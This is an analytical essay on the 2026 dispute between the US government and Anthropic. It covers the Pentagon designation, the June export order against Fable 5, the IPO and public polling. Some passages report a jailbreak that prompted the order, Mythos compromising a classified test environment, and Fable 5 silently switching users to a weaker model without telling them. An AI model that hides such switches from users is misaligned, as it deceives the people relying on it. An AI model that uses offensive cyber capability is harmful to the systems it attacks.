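The public objection came from a trade association. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI, wrote on 4 March that it was "concerned" about the designation. Even investors with billions at stake preferred not to criticise officials by name, which is modest evidence that the government's threats discouraged speech.

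Investors' potential losses depended on how far the ban reached. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that Nvidia does business with the military and also sells Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have forced Nvidia to choose between the military and Anthropic, but the formal letter of 4 March was far narrower.

Some investors were calm about that narrower version. Russell, a fund manager at Alpha Funds, told Fortune that he expected no "real negative impact" because it was "really just one contract". Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion by 1 June is stronger evidence that investors' fears had eased. There is no public report that the designation delayed a funding round or lowered its valuation.

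### The expected loss under each reading of the ban

An investor in early March could have estimated the risk with a simple formula:

expected loss = p × s × d × R,

where p is the chance that the ban takes effect, s is the share of revenue it stops, d is how long it lasts in years and R is annual revenue. The example below uses February's run rate of $14 billion for R.

Under the narrow reading, s is about 1 percent. Fortune reported that Bloomberg had put the Pentagon contract at roughly that share of annual revenue. The IPO prospectus later put all government contracts at less than 1 percent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). For the broad reading, the example assumes that half of revenue came from customers who would have had to choose between Claude and the Pentagon, and the probabilities are also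 assumed.

| Reading | Chance (assumed) | Share of revenue | Duration | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 1%, from the reports above | 1 year (assumed) | $126m |
| Broad, quickly blocked by a court | 20% | 50% (assumed) | 27 days, the time until Lin's injunction | $104m |
| Broad, in force for a year | 20% | 50% (assumed) | 1 year (assumed) | $1.4bn |

The broad ban has about the same expected cost as the narrow one if a court quickly blocks it, but about eleven times as much if it lasts a year. An investor who trusted the courts to act quickly could therefore stay calm even if they thought Hegseth might try to enforce his post.

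The formula omits several important factors. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled by May, so the same percentages would mean more dollars. Some customers might leave out of caution and never return. Most importantly, losing Nvidia's chips or Amazon's data centres could have stopped sales to all customers, including those with no connection to the Pentagon. Multiplying that loss by a low probability gives a tolerable average, but an investor with most of a fund in Anthropic also had to consider the worst case.

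Anthropic forecast to the court that it would lose several billion dollars in 2026 if the measures took effect. The comparable figure in the example is $7 billion, the cost of a year-long broad ban before weighting by its 20 percent probability. The two figures are similar in size, but the example's depends almost entirely on the assumed 50 percent share.

### The June shutdown and preparations for the IPO

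Eleven days before the export order, Anthropic sent its draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, and said the offering would depend on "market conditions and other factors". Analysts at the time mostly discussed the business. The day after the filing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described Anthropic as ahead of its competitors but warned that Google's spending could make the lead short-lived. On 9 June, PitchBook (2026), which tracks private investment, wanted the filing to answer questions such as whether the founders would keep control.

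The shutdown made government intervention much harder to ignore. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026), "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," and argued that investors should have seen it coming. That same week, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The exclusion was still costing Anthropic business, though little compared with its total sales.

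The order did not stop the IPO, and there is no good evidence that it caused a delay. Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October, almost five months after the confidential draft, but an SEC review can take months, and Anthropic missed no announced date. The accounts show no obvious damage either. All 18 days of the shutdown fell in the second quarter, for which Rijo reports a profit of $974 million, though the profit might have been larger without the shutdown.

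Amazon increased the stated value of its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in the same quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Companies usually revalue private holdings when a new funding round sets a price, so the increase may not reflect Amazon's confidence in Anthropic during the shutdown. If Amazon used the valuation that Anthropic already had on 1 June, the increase is not evidence of how it responded to the order.

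### The political risks in Anthropic's filing

Risks take up about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's registration statement, or S-1, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Reuters had seen a version earlier in October. Its report, published by Business Standard as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), quotes the warning that Anthropic "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February ban and the designation. Anthropic also warns in the filing that the government could take another action like the June export order.

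According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its opinions could create further trouble with officials, who might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. The company listed a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the unpublished White House review framework among its open issues with the federal government. It also said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy.

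Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they mention many things that never happen. Government contractors routinely warn about politics, and SpaceX warned in its IPO filing that worse relations with US agencies could seriously harm its business. But SpaceX depends on the government as a customer, while Anthropic gets less than 1 percent of its revenue from government agencies and worries more that official hostility will spread to commercial customers. Nolan reports that these customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Such demands would be natural after June, when many customers found that their contracts gave them no remedy.

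By October, Anthropic had seven months of sales records from which to estimate its losses. Yet in the quoted warning it says only that it "may" lose revenue, and Reuters gives no figure for losses so far. Anthropic's incentives had also changed. In March, it was asking a judge for urgent help and had reason to stress how much it could lose, but by October it was trying to sell shares.

Investors who buy Anthropic's shares have little power to make the company more conciliatory. They can sell if they think Amodei is too combative, but they have almost no chance of voting him out. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects most of the board.

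*Anthropic IPO Preview* reported that OpenAI had also filed confidentially for an IPO. Investors therefore could not yet check whether OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, described the same risks as Anthropic.

### Whether growth hid the cost

The IPO is strong evidence that investors thought Anthropic could survive the pressure. Telecompaper's *Anthropic prices 980 million IPO shares at USD 83* reports that the company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 980 million at $83, raising $81.3 billion, about a quarter more than the most the original plan could have raised. Buyers had read about the political risks, and the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon exclusion less than eight weeks earlier.

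Nobody knows what investors would have paid without the pressure, so the IPO price does not show that the pressure was harmless. A 5 percent reduction in the valuation because of political risk, for example, would be about $79 billion, nearly as much as the whole offering raised, but nobody could detect it in a valuation that had almost quadrupled since February.

Slower revenue growth is a possible but weak sign of harm. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from a preliminary third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion that revenue had grown 45 percent in three months, which he considered poor for Anthropic. He attributed this to users' dislike of several Opus models, Fable 5's problems with data retention, and how impressive OpenAI's Astra was. He also mentioned claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter. Fable 5 came back on the first day of that quarter,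 so the export order could have lowered that quarter's revenue only through customers who stayed away afterwards. These customers cannot be separated in the total from those who preferred Astra.

The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million has a clearer cause, since Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity. Anthropic could also afford a temporary loss of sales, because it had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. A long ban would be much more dangerous, because Anthropic needs growing sales to pay for its commitments to buy computing power, which Rijo puts at $895.4 billion.

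Investors may also have cared more about Anthropic's business than about government pressure. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes discussed what Anthropic would have to do to justify a price of about 31 times annualised July revenue: turn heavy use into lasting revenue, raise its margins from an estimated 44 percent to 70 percent, keep customers from moving to OpenAI, and have cash left after paying for the next generation of computing. A serious government ban would make all of these harder, but ordinary competition could also prevent them.

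### Signs beyond Anthropic

Other large AI companies did not struggle to raise money, which suggests that government pressure had not frightened investors away from AI in general. Mistral raised €3 billion in September, although investors may have liked it partly because American developers had become less dependable. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*. It raised the money on 12 June, the date of the export order, but Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic after the stock market had closed. SpaceX's success is therefore evidence of investors' mood after the Pentagon dispute, but not of their response to the order.

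These deals count against the broadest predictions of a chill in investment, and the predictions themselves are not evidence of one. But the deals don't rule out a chill among smaller companies, which could not easily pay for lawsuits in two courts. Axios noted that venture capitalists have historically avoided start-ups with deep government ties. In China, the study of platform rules found that early-stage funding fell most sharply, which data on a few of the largest companies would not have shown.

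There is still no comparable evidence for American start-ups and defence technology companies. A researcher could compare early-stage funding for AI start-ups that sell to the Pentagon with funding for those that don't, before and after February. The results would be hard to interpret, because Claude's exclusion left an opening for other suppliers, which could raise their funding and hide an increase in investors' fear of the government.

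The share prices of Anthropic's listed partners are also hard to use as a measure of investors' response. Suppose that Amazon's stake in Anthropic made up 5 percent of Amazon's market value. A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's value would then lower Amazon's share price by only 0.5 percent, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's movement. The share prices of Nvidia and Google have the same problem. Both companies also sell to or compete with Anthropic's rivals, so bad news for Anthropic could help part of their business.

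Anthropic now has a daily share price, which makes an event study possible for the first time. A D.C. Circuit decision on whether to rehear the Pentagon case would be a useful event to study if it surprised investors. But an event study requires months of ordinary trading beforehand, and Anthropic's first weeks were unusual. AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) described fears of an AI bubble on the day of the listing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, and opponents of data centres had just won seats in Congress. For now, a researcher would do better to compare Anthropic's shares with those of other AI companies on the day of a ruling than to rely on Anthropic's short trading history.

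## How AI sceptics and supporters judge government pressure

An "AI sceptic" may doubt what the technology can do, or may doubt that its benefits justify its risks or the power of its owners. These doubts lead to different views of the same government action. James Lewis, a technology policy specialist, doubts the technology's capabilities, and in an essay for CEPA he called the danger behind the June export order an "imaginary threat". Analysts at the Stimson Center accept that Mythos is powerful but object to who controls it. They argue that Anthropic's selective releases and the government's export controls both concentrate power in a few companies and agencies. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, shares some of both doubts. He thinks Mythos probably falls short of general human-level intelligence, but that a system can do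 harm without reaching it.

Supporters of AI disagree among themselves just as much. The think tank R Street wants fast development with few restrictions. Advocates of military use want the armed forces to have the best models on the government's terms. Leslie Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, read the D.C. Circuit's ruling as confirming that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with operations. Some developers want binding safety rules. Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the export order, called for mandatory testing of frontier models. Anthropic, his company, had also asked for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

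Doubts about AI's capability helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, because if chatbots are unreliable, Anthropic was right to keep them away from autonomous weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) reported that some experts blamed years of industry marketing for persuading the government to use AI in high-stakes tasks. In the June dispute, the same doubts hurt Anthropic by making its warnings about Mythos look like advertising.

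### Whether developers invited control by overstating the danger

Opponents of AI regulation often say that Anthropic brought the export order on itself. According to *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay against licensing, no company has done more to "whip up a panic" about frontier models. These critics are claiming both that Anthropic exaggerated and that the exaggeration led officials to act.

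The day before the order, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which tested the first claim. It reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, the April model that preceded Mythos 5, and separated finding flaws in software from writing code that exploits them, two skills that Anthropic had praised together.

The evidence for a jump in exploitation is strong. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend.

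Some sceptics pointed to tests in which GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored about the same. Raffi Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, cited a simulated attack that GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Epoch explains that close results can mislead because some testers used a weaker early version of Mythos Preview and some benchmarks were too easy to separate the models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also found "a step up over previous frontier models".

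Anthropic's claim about finding flaws is harder to confirm. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their code, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one low-severity flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Curl is a hard test, though, because other AI scanners had reportedly already checked its code. Epoch concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and identifying more accurately which flaws matter.

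Anthropic may therefore have overstated one of the two improvements, but Lewis was wrong to call the threat imaginary. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, who had made an alarmed video about the model, put himself at "50/50" on that question. Lewis is more persuasive when he argues that if intelligence agencies had evidence of the danger, they should have released some of it. The evidence that did emerge was second-hand. In *The AI Kill Switch*, Ojha relays a report in *The Economist* that the head of the NSA told Senator Mark Warner that Mythos had compromised "almost all" of a classified environment within hours. Ojha thinks this was probably a controlled test, and the public reports do not show what access the model started with or how much people helped it.

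The second claim, that Anthropic's warnings led to the order, is only partly convincing. The warnings surely made officials quicker to believe that a jailbreak was serious. But officials also had Amazon's report and the NSA's own assessment, and two weeks later they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. If Mythos was dangerous, fewer warnings from Anthropic would have left officials less informed without making the model any safer.

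### Whether a one-off order does more damage than a licensing law

R Street called the June order the "mandatory preclearance regime" that the president had disclaimed ten days earlier, and said it was applied with less process than the voluntary regime. It warned that any administration could now use the same tool against any company that became inconvenient. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described a "backdoor licensing regime" in a Fortune column republished by MEXC. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argues that an unexplained recall is worse than the formal licensing its writers had opposed, because companies will "slow-walk new models" when they cannot tell what will trigger another recall.

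R Street overstates part of its case when it says export controls work only where there are physical goods to track. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer setting out the government's case, points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026) that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. R Street also says a user could hide behind a private network or forward Fable's answers abroad. Those are real enforcement problems, but a control can delay an adversary even if some users evade it.

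The comparison with licensing also looks weak if one counts only the days lost. Suppose a law delayed every major release by 30 days, the longest government review under the June executive order. Suppose that without the law each release ran a 10 percent risk of an 18-day shutdown. The expected loss per release would be

- with the law: 30 days
- without it: 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 days.

On these invented odds, the one-off order is worse only if a day of shutdown does about 17 times as much harm as a day of waiting. A day of shutdown is more harmful because customers have already built the model into their work, but 17 times is a high threshold.

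The critics' case depends on how other developers respond. If every developer holds back its models for a month to consult officials, the industry suffers the delay of a licensing law without getting a licence. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 was one such delay, though it lasted only 13 days. Nobody knew on 12 June that the shutdown would end after 18 days, and companies have to plan for orders that could be worse than average. The argument is therefore plausible if the industry expects more such orders, but it would be wrong if the June order turned out to be a single event.

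### Whether Anthropic got what it asked for

When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Two days later, critics had a stronger argument. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the company's complaint about the export order sounded like "regulation for thee, not for me".

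SE Gyges (2026) makes the most careful version of this argument in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, which goes through Amodei's proposal clause by clause. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model if a third-party assessment showed that it posed unacceptable risks. He limited this power to four dangers and asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Gyges concludes that Anthropic got all of this "letter for letter and word for word".

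| Amodei's condition | How Gyges thinks the order met it | What Anthropic had proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party assessment | Amazon reported the jailbreak | A qualified evaluator: either a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects |
| Four risks only: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that worsens them | The report concerned cybersecurity | The same |
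| Protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions | Anthropic could go to court | Safeguards in procedure and structure as well as in the courts |

Gyges is right about the type of risk but wrong about the rest. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells its models, so it was not the kind of independent evaluator Amodei described. Gyges also says that, to his knowledge, Anthropic never asked for protection beyond the ordinary courts. But Anthropic wrote in the legislative framework it released with the essay that an agency's authority needs "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards against overbroad discretion.

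He also suspects that Anthropic expected the rules to fall on others, especially open-source projects, academics and smaller companies, but the published thresholds do not support this. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its framework, the rules would cover a model only if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and its developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Academics and small companies would be exempt, but a large company that publishes open weights could be covered.

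Anthropic can therefore object to the June order without contradicting itself. Ojha, who is critical of the order, points out that Amodei asked for known thresholds and an independent assessment before a model's release, but got an opaque intervention afterwards.

Amodei wants AI regulation to resemble aviation regulation, but aviation authorities sometimes ground aircraft before they have finished investigating. A law on that model would probably need a similar emergency power, which officials could use on a Friday evening with incomplete evidence. Published standards would require them to explain their decision soon afterwards, but would not guarantee Anthropic a hearing first.

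### Whether elected officials should decide on military use

The simplest reason to let the government decide how the military uses AI is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. That reason doesn't depend on whether Hegseth behaved well. The Pentagon's demand was also a general one, made before it punished anyone. In mid-February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that it was pressing four leading developers to allow use for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and intelligence collection.

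Some respondents to Change Research's March survey, *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), put the argument more bluntly. One Republican compared Anthropic to a fork maker "saying you aren't allowed to use them right handed". Another respondent said that a company that had accepted $200 million could not dictate the terms afterwards. But Anthropic's limits were already in force when the Pentagon signed that agreement in July 2025.

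The usual reply is that the law has gaps. Amodei raised one about surveillance in February, and his June essay warns that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. He proposes legal accountability, under which fully autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. He therefore accepts that public institutions should have the final say, but he disagrees with the Pentagon about which institution should decide and what a supplier may refuse in the meantime.

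The other reply is that even if officials alone should decide how the military uses AI, they can do so by choosing another supplier. The democratic argument doesn't require them to punish a company for criticising them in public, as Judge Lin found they had done. The two rulings suggest that supporters of military control are right that the decision belongs to officials, but that officials went too far, as Anthropic's defenders argue.

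### Whether any restraint is better than none

Some people who distrust the AI industry were simply pleased to see it restrained. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* describes widespread gloating on social media, and Gyges admitted to some schadenfreude. A serious argument for welcoming the restraint is that if frontier models are dangerous and Congress does nothing, an improvised order may be the only way to restrain them. The June order also led Anthropic to add a stronger classifier and promise government evaluators early access to important new models.

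Even so, several people who take the risks seriously opposed it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that "No good policy gets announced shortly after 5pm eastern on a Friday." In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, he noted that the order directly harmed safety by shutting out the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests Anthropic's models for dangerous behaviour. Krikorian added that the administration had told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while the order was in force. These restrictions make it harder for everyone to judge whether the model is safe.

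A restraint may also fail to reduce the industry's power. The Stimson Center argues that limits on access leave AI in the hands of a few companies and agencies, which disadvantages its users. It also criticises the restrictions Anthropic itself imposes. At launch, Fable 5 silently switched to a weaker model when a user appeared to be trying to copy its abilities. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible only after researchers protested.

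R Street argues that arbitrary orders discredit later rules because companies learn to game a system they do not respect. Polling so far offers little evidence for this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed largely the same panel of Americans in February and March and again from 16 June to 19 July, partly during the shutdown. The share who thought the government had done too much to regulate AI stayed at 8 percent, while the share who thought it had done too little went from 65 to 68 percent, a change within the margin of error.

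Those figures describe the general public, which had barely noticed the order. The damage R Street predicts would appear among companies, whose cooperation a regulator needs, and among allied governments. An improvised restraint can therefore be better than none in the short term and still make a lasting one harder to establish. Which effect is larger depends on whether Congress would have acted without the order, and by early December it had passed no law imposing a lasting restraint.

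### What the public thinks

Most of the polls on the Pentagon dispute favoured Anthropic. Morning Consult conducted *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) for ITIF, a technology think tank, two days before the ban. An Economist poll by YouGov (2026) followed in early March. The most useful surveys on the power to stop a dangerous model are Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), taken during the shutdown, and *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), taken just before it by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules.

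| Poll | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 1,976 adults, 25 February | Companies may restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must give the military full access | 53% to 29% for companies |
| YouGov | US adults, 6–9 March | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use AI tools any way it wants | 44% to 25% for companies |
| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters, 8–12 March | Side with Anthropic or with Hegseth | 47% to 31% for Anthropic |
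| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no rules | 63% to 17% for a ban |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, 18–19 June | Government or AI companies should generally have the final say in safety disputes | 49% to 15% for government |

In March the public backed companies in the Pentagon dispute, and in June it backed the government in the export dispute. A preference for caution would explain both results, because each time the public sided with whoever wanted to limit AI. YouGov's breakdown fits this explanation. People who expected AI to harm society supported the companies' right to set limits by 52 percent to 18, while those who expected it to do good were almost evenly divided, with 45 percent favouring the military and 40 percent the companies.

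Party loyalty mattered much more in the Pentagon dispute. In the Change Research survey, 78 percent of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 62 percent of Republicans with Hegseth. By contrast, Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans wanted the government to have the final say on safety.

The wording also changed the answers. ITIF asked about "AI-powered mass surveillance", and 54 percent called it too dangerous. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults about military use of AI in surveillance "for security purposes", and they split 45 to 44 percent in favour. In Verasight's survey, 81 percent of respondents supported letting the federal government block an AI system "if it is found to pose a risk". The question did not specify who would find the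 risk or how serious it had to be, and the published results list no option for the undecided, so the figure can't be read as approval of the June order.

Most respondents knew little about the disputes. In ITIF's survey, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. When Verasight asked whom they trusted more to judge whether the model was safe, 30 percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic and 56 percent said they were not familiar enough to answer. Anthropic's campaign for regulation has not won it much trust either. Only 9 percent thought AI companies proposed rules mainly to protect the public, while 43 percent thought the companies mainly wanted to benefit themselves.

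On military use, respondents were more favourable to coercion when the question mentioned emergency laws. ITIF found that 45 percent opposed using such laws to make AI companies comply and 35 percent supported it, including a majority of Republicans. A Data for Progress poll for the campaign group Demand Progress found 53 percent opposed, but it asked about compelling "unrestricted access" for military operations, which sounds more drastic.

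### Where opponents agree and where they differ

Almost none of these writers defend how officials issued the June order. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* calls for Congress to pass a law with clear standards and civilian oversight. Krikorian asks for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check on it. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement from a community of security researchers, accepts that states have a right to regulate AI companies but calls for a more transparent process. Amodei's proposals would provide most of the same safeguards. Gyges thinks Anthropic deserved the export order but called the Pentagon's campaign a "ham-handed power grab".

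There is less agreement about what the law should say. Amodei would let the government block models. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* opposes a licensing system and voices the suspicion that Anthropic will use the June precedent to win one. The Stimson Center would focus on defending computer systems and keeping models open. It points out that the administration proposed cutting the civilian cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million for 2027 while tightening control over AI.

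Some of these disagreements are factual, and better evidence could narrow them. A central one is how much time a restriction gains. The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, while Lewis believes at least four other countries already have hacking abilities close to America's. The value of the delay also depends on how fast defenders can repair their software. According to Krikorian, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects by late May, and maintainers had patched 97, or about 6 percent. Many of the disclosures were recent, but at that pace a few weeks without Fable 5 would have provided little protection, and defenders would have lost a tool for writing patches.

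Evidence will not settle who should hold the power to switch a model off. People who fear the state more than the companies will accept some dangerous releases to avoid arbitrary orders, and people who fear the companies more will make the opposite trade. When ITIF asked Americans whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, an independent scientific or ethics board was the most popular choice among the groups named, at 22 percent. The military and AI companies each received 14 percent, and a quarter of respondents were not sure.
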